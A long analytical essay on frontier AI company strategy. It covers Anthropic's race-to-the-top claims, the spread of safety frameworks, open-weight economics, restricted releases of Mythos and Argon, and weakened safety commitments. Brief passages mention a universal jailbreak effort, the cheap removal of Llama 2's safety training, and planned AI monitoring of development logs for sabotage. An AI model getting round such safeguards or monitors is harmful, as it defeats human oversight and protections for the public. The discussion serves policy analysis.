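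The best-known example of influence over rivals partly counts against the premise. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the non-profit introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. A safety framework is a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop and pitch the idea, describes its origins in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He now works at Anthropic and led the latest rewrite of its framework. The idea therefore came from people who had no frontier model to sell, but they needed a serious developer to try it first. Anthropic did so in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was still the strongest model available.

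Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top also works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz bases his main objection on this. In his reply to the November essay, he argues that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and is drawing its rivals into both. He thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate. If so, Anthropic is speeding up the race to superintelligence in return for a small improvement in safety, when it could have had much of the same influence from second place.

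Amodei had already answered in October, in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints. He says experience has taught him that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. That is plausible, since a rival is more likely to study a company that is beating it. But he does not compare Anthropic's influence now with its influence when it was behind, and his disagreement with Mowshowitz depends on that comparison.

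### Do rivals copy good practices?

Amodei describes how hiring can push other companies to copy Anthropic's responsible practices. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for one of these practices. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and journalists create similar pressure.

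This could work well in an industry short of skilled people, because losing a good researcher hurts a company more than publishing a policy does. But the only evidence for it is the recollection of the chief executive whose strategy it supports. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values, giving the companies they reject an exaggerated picture of what researchers care about. The mechanism also favours practices that candidates can easily see and mention in a rejection email, such as a published framework, over those that hardly any applicant can judge, such as how well a company secures its servers.

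The spread of safety frameworks is a better test. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published its own in May 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) claims credit for encouraging both and says they came "within a few months". That phrase is accurate for OpenAI, which took three months, but understates the eight months Google DeepMind took.

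Governments also pushed developers to publish safety policies. In October 2023, before its AI summit at Bletchley Park, Britain asked the leading developers to do so. In May 2024, days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the UK government announced that it and South Korea had secured safety commitments from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul. The companies agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's first comparison of safety policies, in August 2024, covered three. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published a policy.

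Dubach (2026) argues in *Two Anthropics* that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks share structural features with Anthropic's, but that all three may have developed in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. Similarity alone can't show that one company caused the others to act. METR was also promoting the same idea to the industry, so it may be another common source.

The timing suggests that different causes mattered at different stages. No law required a framework in 2023, so Anthropic's example and METR's advocacy probably explain more of OpenAI's decision than regulation does. Even Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, credits the company in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop their own frameworks. The later wave, which included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, fits the summit deadline much better.

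Not every company that made the summit pledge published a framework, however. Four more companies joined the original 16, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the 20 as having published nothing, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR didn't count as full frameworks. The other twelve had published frameworks that included safeguards on how a model is released, but fewer adopted the most demanding parts, with only nine setting capability thresholds and eight giving conditions for halting development.

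Regulation and copying also worked together. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all call for developers to produce documents of roughly this kind. Karnofsky says policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry much, so they find it easier to require what companies already do. On this view, Anthropic's example mattered partly because it gave legislators an existing practice to write into law. This is probably the best version of the race to the top, since a law also applies to companies that recruits can't pressure into adopting safety practices.

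A faster and clearer case came in September 2026, when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon pledged the same, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes. Altman's pledge was specific and came before the White House Accord recommended anything similar. It also came when Anthropic was at the front, which fits Amodei's claim about the value of leading. But OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, so he may have needed little persuading. Mowshowitz adds that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

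Dubach proposes comparing how quickly frontier capabilities and safety practices spread. Based on evidence up to May 2026, he thought capabilities were spreading faster. Later figures mostly support this. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a proprietary model had reached only 64 days earlier, while safety frameworks took about a year and a half to reach twelve companies. Some safeguards have spread more quickly. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it points to similar ones in OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August. But OpenAI's framework already called for such safeguards, so this may be another case of parallel development.

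Rivals can also copy a company that weakens its commitments. If Anthropic is as influential as it believes, its competitors will have noticed when it dropped its implied promise to pause alone. Karnofsky had to answer the charge that this was starting a race to the bottom. He replied that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy, so admitting it did little harm. He wants other companies to adopt the new version, which relies on published goals and risk reports.

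### Does the company speed up the race?

Amodei admits that leading "also accelerates the field" and calls this a real tension in the strategy. How much it matters depends on what would have happened without Anthropic.

Some of Anthropic's resources would have gone into AI anyway. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, and another developer would have bought many of its chips. The money for new data centres is more likely to be money that AI would not otherwise have received. Calvin complains about roughly $500 billion of computing deals, and some investors who backed those plans wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Anthropic also adds to the competitive pressure on its rivals.

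Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much good a new entrant would have to do to make up for this. In his model, going from two racing companies to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, which takes cumulative hazard from 0.755 to 1.386. The third company must therefore cut the industry's hazard by 46% to leave the world as safe as before. A fourth company raises the chance to 81% and must cut hazard by about 17%. A fifth adds no further risk, because the others are already putting all the compute they can into research.

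The model assumes identical companies, so these results do not estimate Anthropic's actual effect. But they do show that joining the race is very hard to justify when only two other companies are serious racers, and much easier when there are many. Anthropic started when OpenAI and Google were the obvious leaders, so its decision to enter needs a stronger defence than its decision to remain.

Anthropic's best evidence of restraint is that it passed up a chance to accelerate the field in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November and set off the commercial race. Anthropic began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

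Anthropic has far more power to accelerate the field now that it is tied for first place. Calvin's list also includes the fact that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei replied that the computing deals and the automation of research were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. That answers a charge of hypocrisy, but it does little to answer the concern about acceleration, because a frontier developer's ordinary business speeds up the field.

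### Can it stay careful as it grows?

In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 document, Matuschak objected that it hardly discussed incentives. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, so a company that expected to resist needed to explain how. Amodei's personal stake has since become enormous. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Dubach counts this as a partial offset, but a personal pledge does not restrict the company.

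Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares Anthropic's valuation over time with the history of its promise to pause if models outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic made the promise when it was worth about $4 billion, still kept it at $183 billion, and dropped it in February 2026, the month it raised money at a $380 billion valuation. By the end of May it was worth $965 billion. The post says these dates don't prove the valuation caused the change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if rivals were "blazing ahead". Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had left the company earlier in the year, reportedly in part over the policy changes, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

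Karnofsky defends the change on its merits. He thinks rigid promises can commit a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety, and he says a unilateral pause was never a main goal of the original policy. He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked certain dangerous abilities, because the old rules would have required a damaging pause if the models had them. He doesn't believe the company judged unreasonably. Dropping the required pause may well make the company more honest in its risk assessments. But his account also shows that commercial pressure reached the people who judge the danger, even at the company that has thought hardest about preventing this.

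Against this, Amodei lists choices that lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, including supporting SB 53, filtering biology requests very strictly, delaying a Mythos model, refusing the Pentagon's terms and not selling to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced some of these decisions. Anthropic gave up some of its lead by holding back Claude in 2022 and delaying Mythos, which is harder than giving up money or goodwill for a company that believes its influence depends on leading.

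Future evidence could settle more of this. It would count in Anthropic's favour if the company held back a finished model on safety grounds while a rival was selling an equally good one, and a chip shortage didn't explain the delay. It would also help if Anthropic acted on an embedded evaluator's warning even at a significant sacrifice. It would count against the company if it loosened a threshold just as a model approached it, or worked to weaken a law that would have bound its rivals equally. Calvin says Anthropic has already come close to working to weaken such a law, with a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

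Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. This is the most important promise in the argument and the hardest to test, and Mowshowitz points out that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. Anthropic already has trouble judging biological risk. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but a large laboratory trial left the company unsure whether the actual risk was high, and such trials take so long that stronger models appear before the trials finish. A company waiting for clear evidence of danger could therefore keep building for a long time.

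### Other reasons to build, and reasons not to

OpenAI has justified its approach differently. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued for releasing steadily more powerful systems so that people, companies and governments have time to adapt, and so that developers learn from real use. On this view, early release is a safety measure, and Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022, which supports its claim to restraint, looks like a lost chance for society to prepare. But gradual release can start a race, as the release of ChatGPT did, and it gives the public no experience of models that exist only inside a company, like those behind the Hugging Face break-in.

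OpenAI's 2018 charter goes further. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is the only rationale here that would reduce the number of companies racing, and that number makes a large difference in Gan's model. The weakness is that OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. Anthropic is now level with OpenAI, and Mark Chen's remark about staying near the frontier does not suggest that OpenAI is preparing to step aside.

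Dubach recounts that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it offered Amodei the chief executive job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach treats this as strong evidence of sincerity, since Amodei turned down the top job at the most valuable AI company in the world. By the charter's logic, though, a merger would have removed a competitor from the race.

Safe Superintelligence is trying to avoid commercial pressure altogether by refusing to sell anything early. It has no customers or product deadlines that might squeeze its safety work. But it plans to advance capabilities as fast as safety allows, so it is still racing other developers. It also gives up most of the influence that Anthropic values, because rivals can't copy practices they never see. Ilya Sutskever moved closer to OpenAI's position in November 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel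 that he might change the plan, partly because he saw value in people encountering powerful AI. He also said that even a direct route to superintelligence would end in a gradual release.

Others think only governments can solve the problem, whatever strategy a developer chooses. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a race to the top ends with every company following the same inadequate practices, and the most careful company makes the enterprise look respectable. A law would bind even the companies that ignore good examples.

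Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* more cautiously argues that the US government should prepare now so that it can slow AI development later if the danger proves real. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers have signed a letter asking for something similar. But the governments that would have to act are reluctant. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, and that China's Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect the incumbents, and that Amodei has no plan for constraining the regulators.

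Amodei wants legislation too, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, but he rejects a halt. He says a halt is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of a lead over China to manage the risk of an authoritarian state building it first. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, so Amodei's case against a halt would have to rest on the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that belief in the essay.

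## What to publish and what to keep closed

Anthropic's race to the top depends on companies publishing their safety practices. But rivals can also copy published training methods, and a company that releases a model's weights gives away the model itself. People call all three openness, but each is a separate decision, and most developers are open about some things and secretive about others.

### Weights, methods and risks

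Releasing a model's weights gives anyone a working copy that they can run on their own machines and alter, but it doesn't show how the developer made the model. Publishing methods means describing the training data, the network's design and the training techniques, so that a skilled team can build something similar if it can afford the compute. Disclosing risks and incidents means telling outsiders what the safety tests found, how the safeguards work and what has gone wrong.

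Anthropic discloses a lot about risk and much less about how it builds its models. When it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it explained which requests its safeguards block and admitted that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request. But it did not release the weights, and *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

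In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, but the paper contained little about the model's dangers. xAI has released the weights of older Grok models, but Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI found that the company shared nothing about its training data, its models' risks or its efforts to reduce them.

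### Why a company would give a model away

Giving away an expensive model makes most sense for a company that earns its money from something else. A free model limits what rivals can charge for theirs:

highest price for a closed model = price of running the open one + value of the difference in quality

Suppose hosting companies charge $3 per million tokens for an open model, and a customer thinks a closed model's better answers are worth another $4. The closed developer can charge that customer at most $7. If the next open model halves the difference in quality, the limit falls to $5. The company that released the weights may earn nothing from these sales, but a company that makes its money from advertising can afford this much more easily than one that depends on model sales.

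Free weights also attract developers, who build tools around a model and find its faults without pay. Some of them will later pay for a larger model from the same company. Cloud companies can charge for running a model that anyone may download, which is part of why Google and Alibaba release open weights. Hardware makers benefit too. AMD, Arm, Dell, Intel and Nvidia all worked with Meta to make its open Muse Glimmer model run well on their products, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*.

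Open models also affect national standing. If developers around the world build on Chinese models, Chinese companies gain influence over the tools and standards that everyone uses. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants the US government to remove hurdles that he says hold back American open models and help foreign developers. He may be right about the competition, but Meta would be among the main beneficiaries of their removal.

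### What the company can't take back

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could do this because it had kept the models' weights closed. If it had released them, copies would have been on thousands of computers, and neither the company nor the government could have switched them off.

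Safeguards are also much weaker on a downloaded model. Many of Fable 5's protections come from classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and pass them to a less capable model. Someone running a downloaded model can leave the classifiers out. The model may still refuse dangerous requests because of its training, but further training can undo this. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

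Rivals also learn from what a developer publishes. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models. As Siegler recounts, Google was still unprepared when the race began. Publishing less would have slowed OpenAI, though Google also benefited for years from a field in which everyone published.

Developers can extract some of a stronger closed model's knowledge by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and Fable 5 has a classifier to detect them. If the weights were released, a rival could generate as many answers as its own chips allowed, and the original developer couldn't detect it.

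### Opening the second-best model

Meta launched Llama in February 2023 and gave away its leading models for the next two years. Then Llama 4 arrived late and disappointed, and Zuckerberg overhauled the AI programme, according to TechYes' *Meta muse spark ai model launch rollout* (2026). The first result, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with its weights closed, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg stressed the "very low cost" of an update released in July. Meta was now trying to win customers on price while keeping control of the model.

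On 10 August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, along with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg in favour of American open models. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta distilled Glimmer from a larger Muse model down to 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. Meta's benchmarks compare it with open models of similar size from Google and Alibaba. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the similarity when it calls Glimmer nearly identical to Muse Spark. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

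The same day, Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It has since released Muse Spark Open, but its best models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, are closed. August was therefore only a partial return to the approach of the Llama years, when Meta opened its best work. By opening models it has already surpassed, Meta can still put pressure on rivals' prices while selling something better itself.

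OpenAI had done something similar a year earlier. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It launched GPT-5, a stronger, closed model, two days later, so it gave up little by releasing the open ones.

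Before publishing the weights, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and stayed below the High capability threshold in the company's safety framework. In biology, it was only slightly better than open models already available. This test is much more relevant than checking whether the released version refuses dangerous requests, because attackers can change that version. However, OpenAI ran the test itself and could not try every method that outsiders would later invent.

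Open weights help Chinese developers with two problems that their American rivals mostly don't have. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and other companies that host their models supply the compute. Foreign customers who wouldn't send confidential documents to a server in China can run the models on their own premises. But a developer gets no share of what independent hosts earn unless its licence requires one. Alibaba seems to have reached the same compromise as Meta, since it releases the weights of many Qwen models but keeps Qwen4-Max closed.

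Mistral has a harder time because its new flagship, Large 4, is no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download. It can't rely on quality alone, but it can offer European businesses and governments a supplier under European law and models that run on their own machines. In June, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access to Mythos when the American order took effect, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. That helped Mistral's argument, because a customer that already holds the weights doesn't face this danger.

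### Release to selected users

A company can take a middle course between open weights and complete secrecy by letting only selected organisations use a model it considers too dangerous to release to everyone. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. *Project Glasswing* describes how companies such as Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase could use the model to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable one. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which access cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

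Google followed a similar plan with Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn. The model's first users were members of the Fairwind Program, which gives governments, hospitals, telephone companies and other defenders early access to models with strong cybersecurity skills. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may give access only to their own security teams, must track who uses it, and can't share or resell it.

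| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, mostly American |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Glasswing | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public gets Fable, with safeguards; Glasswing partners get Mythos |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both under a US order | Some early testers keep Mythos Preview |
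| Late June | The US government relaxes the order | Over 100 US companies and agencies regain Mythos, then Fable returns worldwide |
| 30 September | Google announces Argon | Selected Fairwind members |
| 13 October | Google opens Argon | Paying developers, businesses and subscribers |
| 9 November | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.2 | Approved security and life-science organisations |
| 30 November | Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud | Verified US public-sector defenders |

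Anthropic's reasons for the restriction changed quickly. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, says that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for general release. One week later Anthropic launched Fable 5 and called its new safeguards robust enough. This was partly because it accepted less precise ones. It had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but at the launch it admitted that Fable's would block some harmless requests, including most in biology and chemistry. It had some evidence that they were strong, since an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. But the speed of the change makes it hard to believe that Anthropic was applying a fixed standard that outsiders could have checked.

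ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) reports that some critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos for publicity. Companies that tested the model later supported the claims about its abilities, and by late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The restriction also had a commercial cost, since Anthropic kept its best model off general sale for nine weeks.

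Google restricted Argon for only 13 days before opening wider access. It used the time for extra tests of the model's safeguards, according to Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*, and kept a version with looser cybersecurity limits for Fairwind members. But Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that Google had always planned to offer Argon to paying customers next, so the restriction looks partly like an ordinary staged launch. Thirteen days is long enough to adjust filters, but defenders can repair little in that time.

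A selected group also leaves out most of the people who need protection. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individual researchers will need tools like Mythos, but the expanded Glasswing had about 200 members. Many of those members maintain widely used software, so one repair can protect millions of people who never use the model. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* says Fairwind has more than 650 partners, and in October Google planned to add hundreds more. A larger programme protects more organisations directly, but it gives attackers more accounts to steal.

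### Measuring transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of what companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, the model itself and its effects after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models. The researchers compiled the other six reports, using an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Klyman joined Google, one of the companies scored, in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his work.

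Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41, although the university's news page gives 40. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, far more than anyone else, and without it the average would be about 36. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and the image company Midjourney had the lowest score, 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14.

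Some of the fall happened because the researchers added indicators and made several others harder. The change in cooperation is easier to interpret. All nine companies that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions prepared reports for the first, but Anthropic and Mistral didn't for the second. Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

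In every part of the Index, the five companies with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without. But IBM, one of the five, raises their average a great deal. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored in the bottom half, so releasing weights is a poor guide to what else a company will disclose.

Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's own priorities, not on industry-wide incentives. The Index's results suggest that customers matter too. For disclosing how they build their models, companies selling only to businesses scored about five times as many points as those serving consumers, perhaps because corporate buyers ask more questions before signing. The pattern is weak because there are only four such companies. The scores are also a year old, and the models behind them, such as OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4, have since been replaced. The Index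 measures what a company discloses, so a developer could score well by thoroughly describing a dangerous model.

### Which kind of openness makes AI safer?

Open weights let researchers study a model without asking its developer. They can look inside the network, retrain it and publish unwelcome results, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account. Defenders can use the model without waiting to be given access, and no single company or government decides who gets it. These are serious advantages, especially if the alternative is that a few companies hold powerful models the public has never seen.

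Gan's finding about full publication is weak evidence for releasing model weights, because a company can release the weights of last year's model and keep its new discoveries secret.

The main argument for closed weights is about time. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, has overlooked a dangerous ability in a new model. The expected harm is roughly

p × h × t

where p is the chance of such a mistake, h is the harm done each week and t is the number of weeks it continues. If Halden sells access over the internet, it might notice the problem and shut the model down after four weeks. If it has released the weights, misuse continues until the rest of the world has adapted, which might take 60. The expected harm is then 15 times as large. Opening the model would have to bring very large benefits to justify this, unless p or h was small. Both are likely to be small for a modest model whose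 abilities people already understand, which is a reasonable defence of Muse Glimmer and gpt-oss.

Supporters of openness reply that a release should be judged by what it adds to what attackers can already get. Withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one can be downloaded. This argument is right for any single release, and OpenAI's tests in 2025 relied partly on it. But if every developer uses it, each release can add only a little to the previous one, and freely available models can become very dangerous without any single release looking reckless.

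Closed weights don't solve the problem permanently either. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The value of restricting a model therefore depends mostly on how much defenders fix in the meantime. Anthropic says AI now finds flaws faster than people can check and fix them, so even a long head start could leave many systems unprotected. For models at the frontier of cybersecurity, it seems better to release to defenders first and delay open weights until the worst flaws have been fixed, provided defenders do fix them.

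Developers still have a duty to be open about risk. A developer may need to hide the details of a working jailbreak or an unpatched flaw, but it can usually publish what it tested, what it found and which incidents occurred without helping an attacker much. The duty is greater when the weights are closed, because outsiders can't check the company's claims on their own copy of the model.

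## Safety promises and who can enforce them

When a model's weights are closed, outsiders depend heavily on what its developer promises. A credible commitment is a promise that would be costly to break, that other people can observe, and that the party it binds can't rewrite. A company has a financial reason to keep its word when

p × c > g

where p is the chance that somebody notices a breach, c is what the company would then lose, and g is what it gains by breaking the promise. If the company can rewrite the promise first, it may never have to pay c at all. Halden's three-year contract with its auditor passes all three tests. OpenAI's unfulfilled 2023 compute pledge failed at least two, because only OpenAI could see and decide how much its safety team got.

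### One threshold, from test to decision

Developers make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and its capability threshold for automated AI research shows how such a policy works.

Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. A doubled pace would fit two years of progress into one. If better algorithms and more compute normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81.

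To cross the threshold, the pace of progress must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Suppose progress without AI's help had slowed from 9-fold a year to 3-fold, and AI researchers brought it back up to 9-fold. AI would then be responsible for half the company's progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It settled on this reading in July, arguing that a steady pace gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration. The argument is reasonable, but under this reading a company can depend on AI researchers without triggering the rule about them.

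Whether the definition has been met is no longer a remote question, and Anthropic decides which evidence counts. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in a year doesn't settle the question, though it sounds close to the definition. Such tasks are only part of research, and the estimate uses the wrong baseline by comparing with a year earlier.

Crossing the threshold calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for sabotage, to study Claude's tendencies systematically, and to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty. It also thinks every developer should be able to argue convincingly that nobody, including hackers backed by a leading state and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal its model to cause a catastrophe, but it does not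 promise to meet this higher standard alone.

Anthropic's experts then draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether its assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power over the board, normally receive the report after that decision. Anthropic needs their approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals' models already pose. It must get an outside review if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need.

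Anthropic is fairly transparent about what it does. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and at least 200 employees read the unredacted version. Until July, all staff with regular clearance could read it. Staff can also report breaches anonymously.

The policy does worse at limiting Anthropic's power to rewrite it. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Some changes made the policy stricter. April's version 3.2, for example, let the trust demand outside reviews and veto the reviewers. But Anthropic's public record of changes also includes its 2024 admission that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The next version of the policy extended the deadline to six months.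 Anthropic said this would prevent rushed work, and it may have, but Anthropic was also able to relax a rule it had broken, which few people bound by a rule can do.

### What a careless rival changes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying a model with High capability, and while developing one with Critical capability, as The Decoder explained. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's management decides.

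The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer, in the words of OpenAI's announcement, "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The duty to announce an adjustment is valuable because critics could then dispute it, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the other conditions were met.

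OpenAI can also drop a category of risk. The first version of its framework set a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own beliefs. In the 2025 version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying it didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing and accepted only that society as a whole must deal with part of the problem.

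The other large American developers kept some discretion over their safety commitments in different ways. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In its framework from the same month, Meta committed to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe. The word "uniquely" exempts a model if a rival's model already makes the same catastrophe possible. In August 2025 xAI set numerical targets, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology. Numerical targets are easier to check than general promises, but xAI chose both the questions and the pass mark.

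Anthropic promises in its policy that if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard, and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. This puts the race to the top in writing, although Anthropic adds that it won't necessarily delay a model to catch up.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic used to make a stronger safety promise than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The 2023 wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advanced faster than the safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a study by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment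 to pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that commitment in February. Anthropic argued that the total danger depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

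The company now promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold, in two situations:

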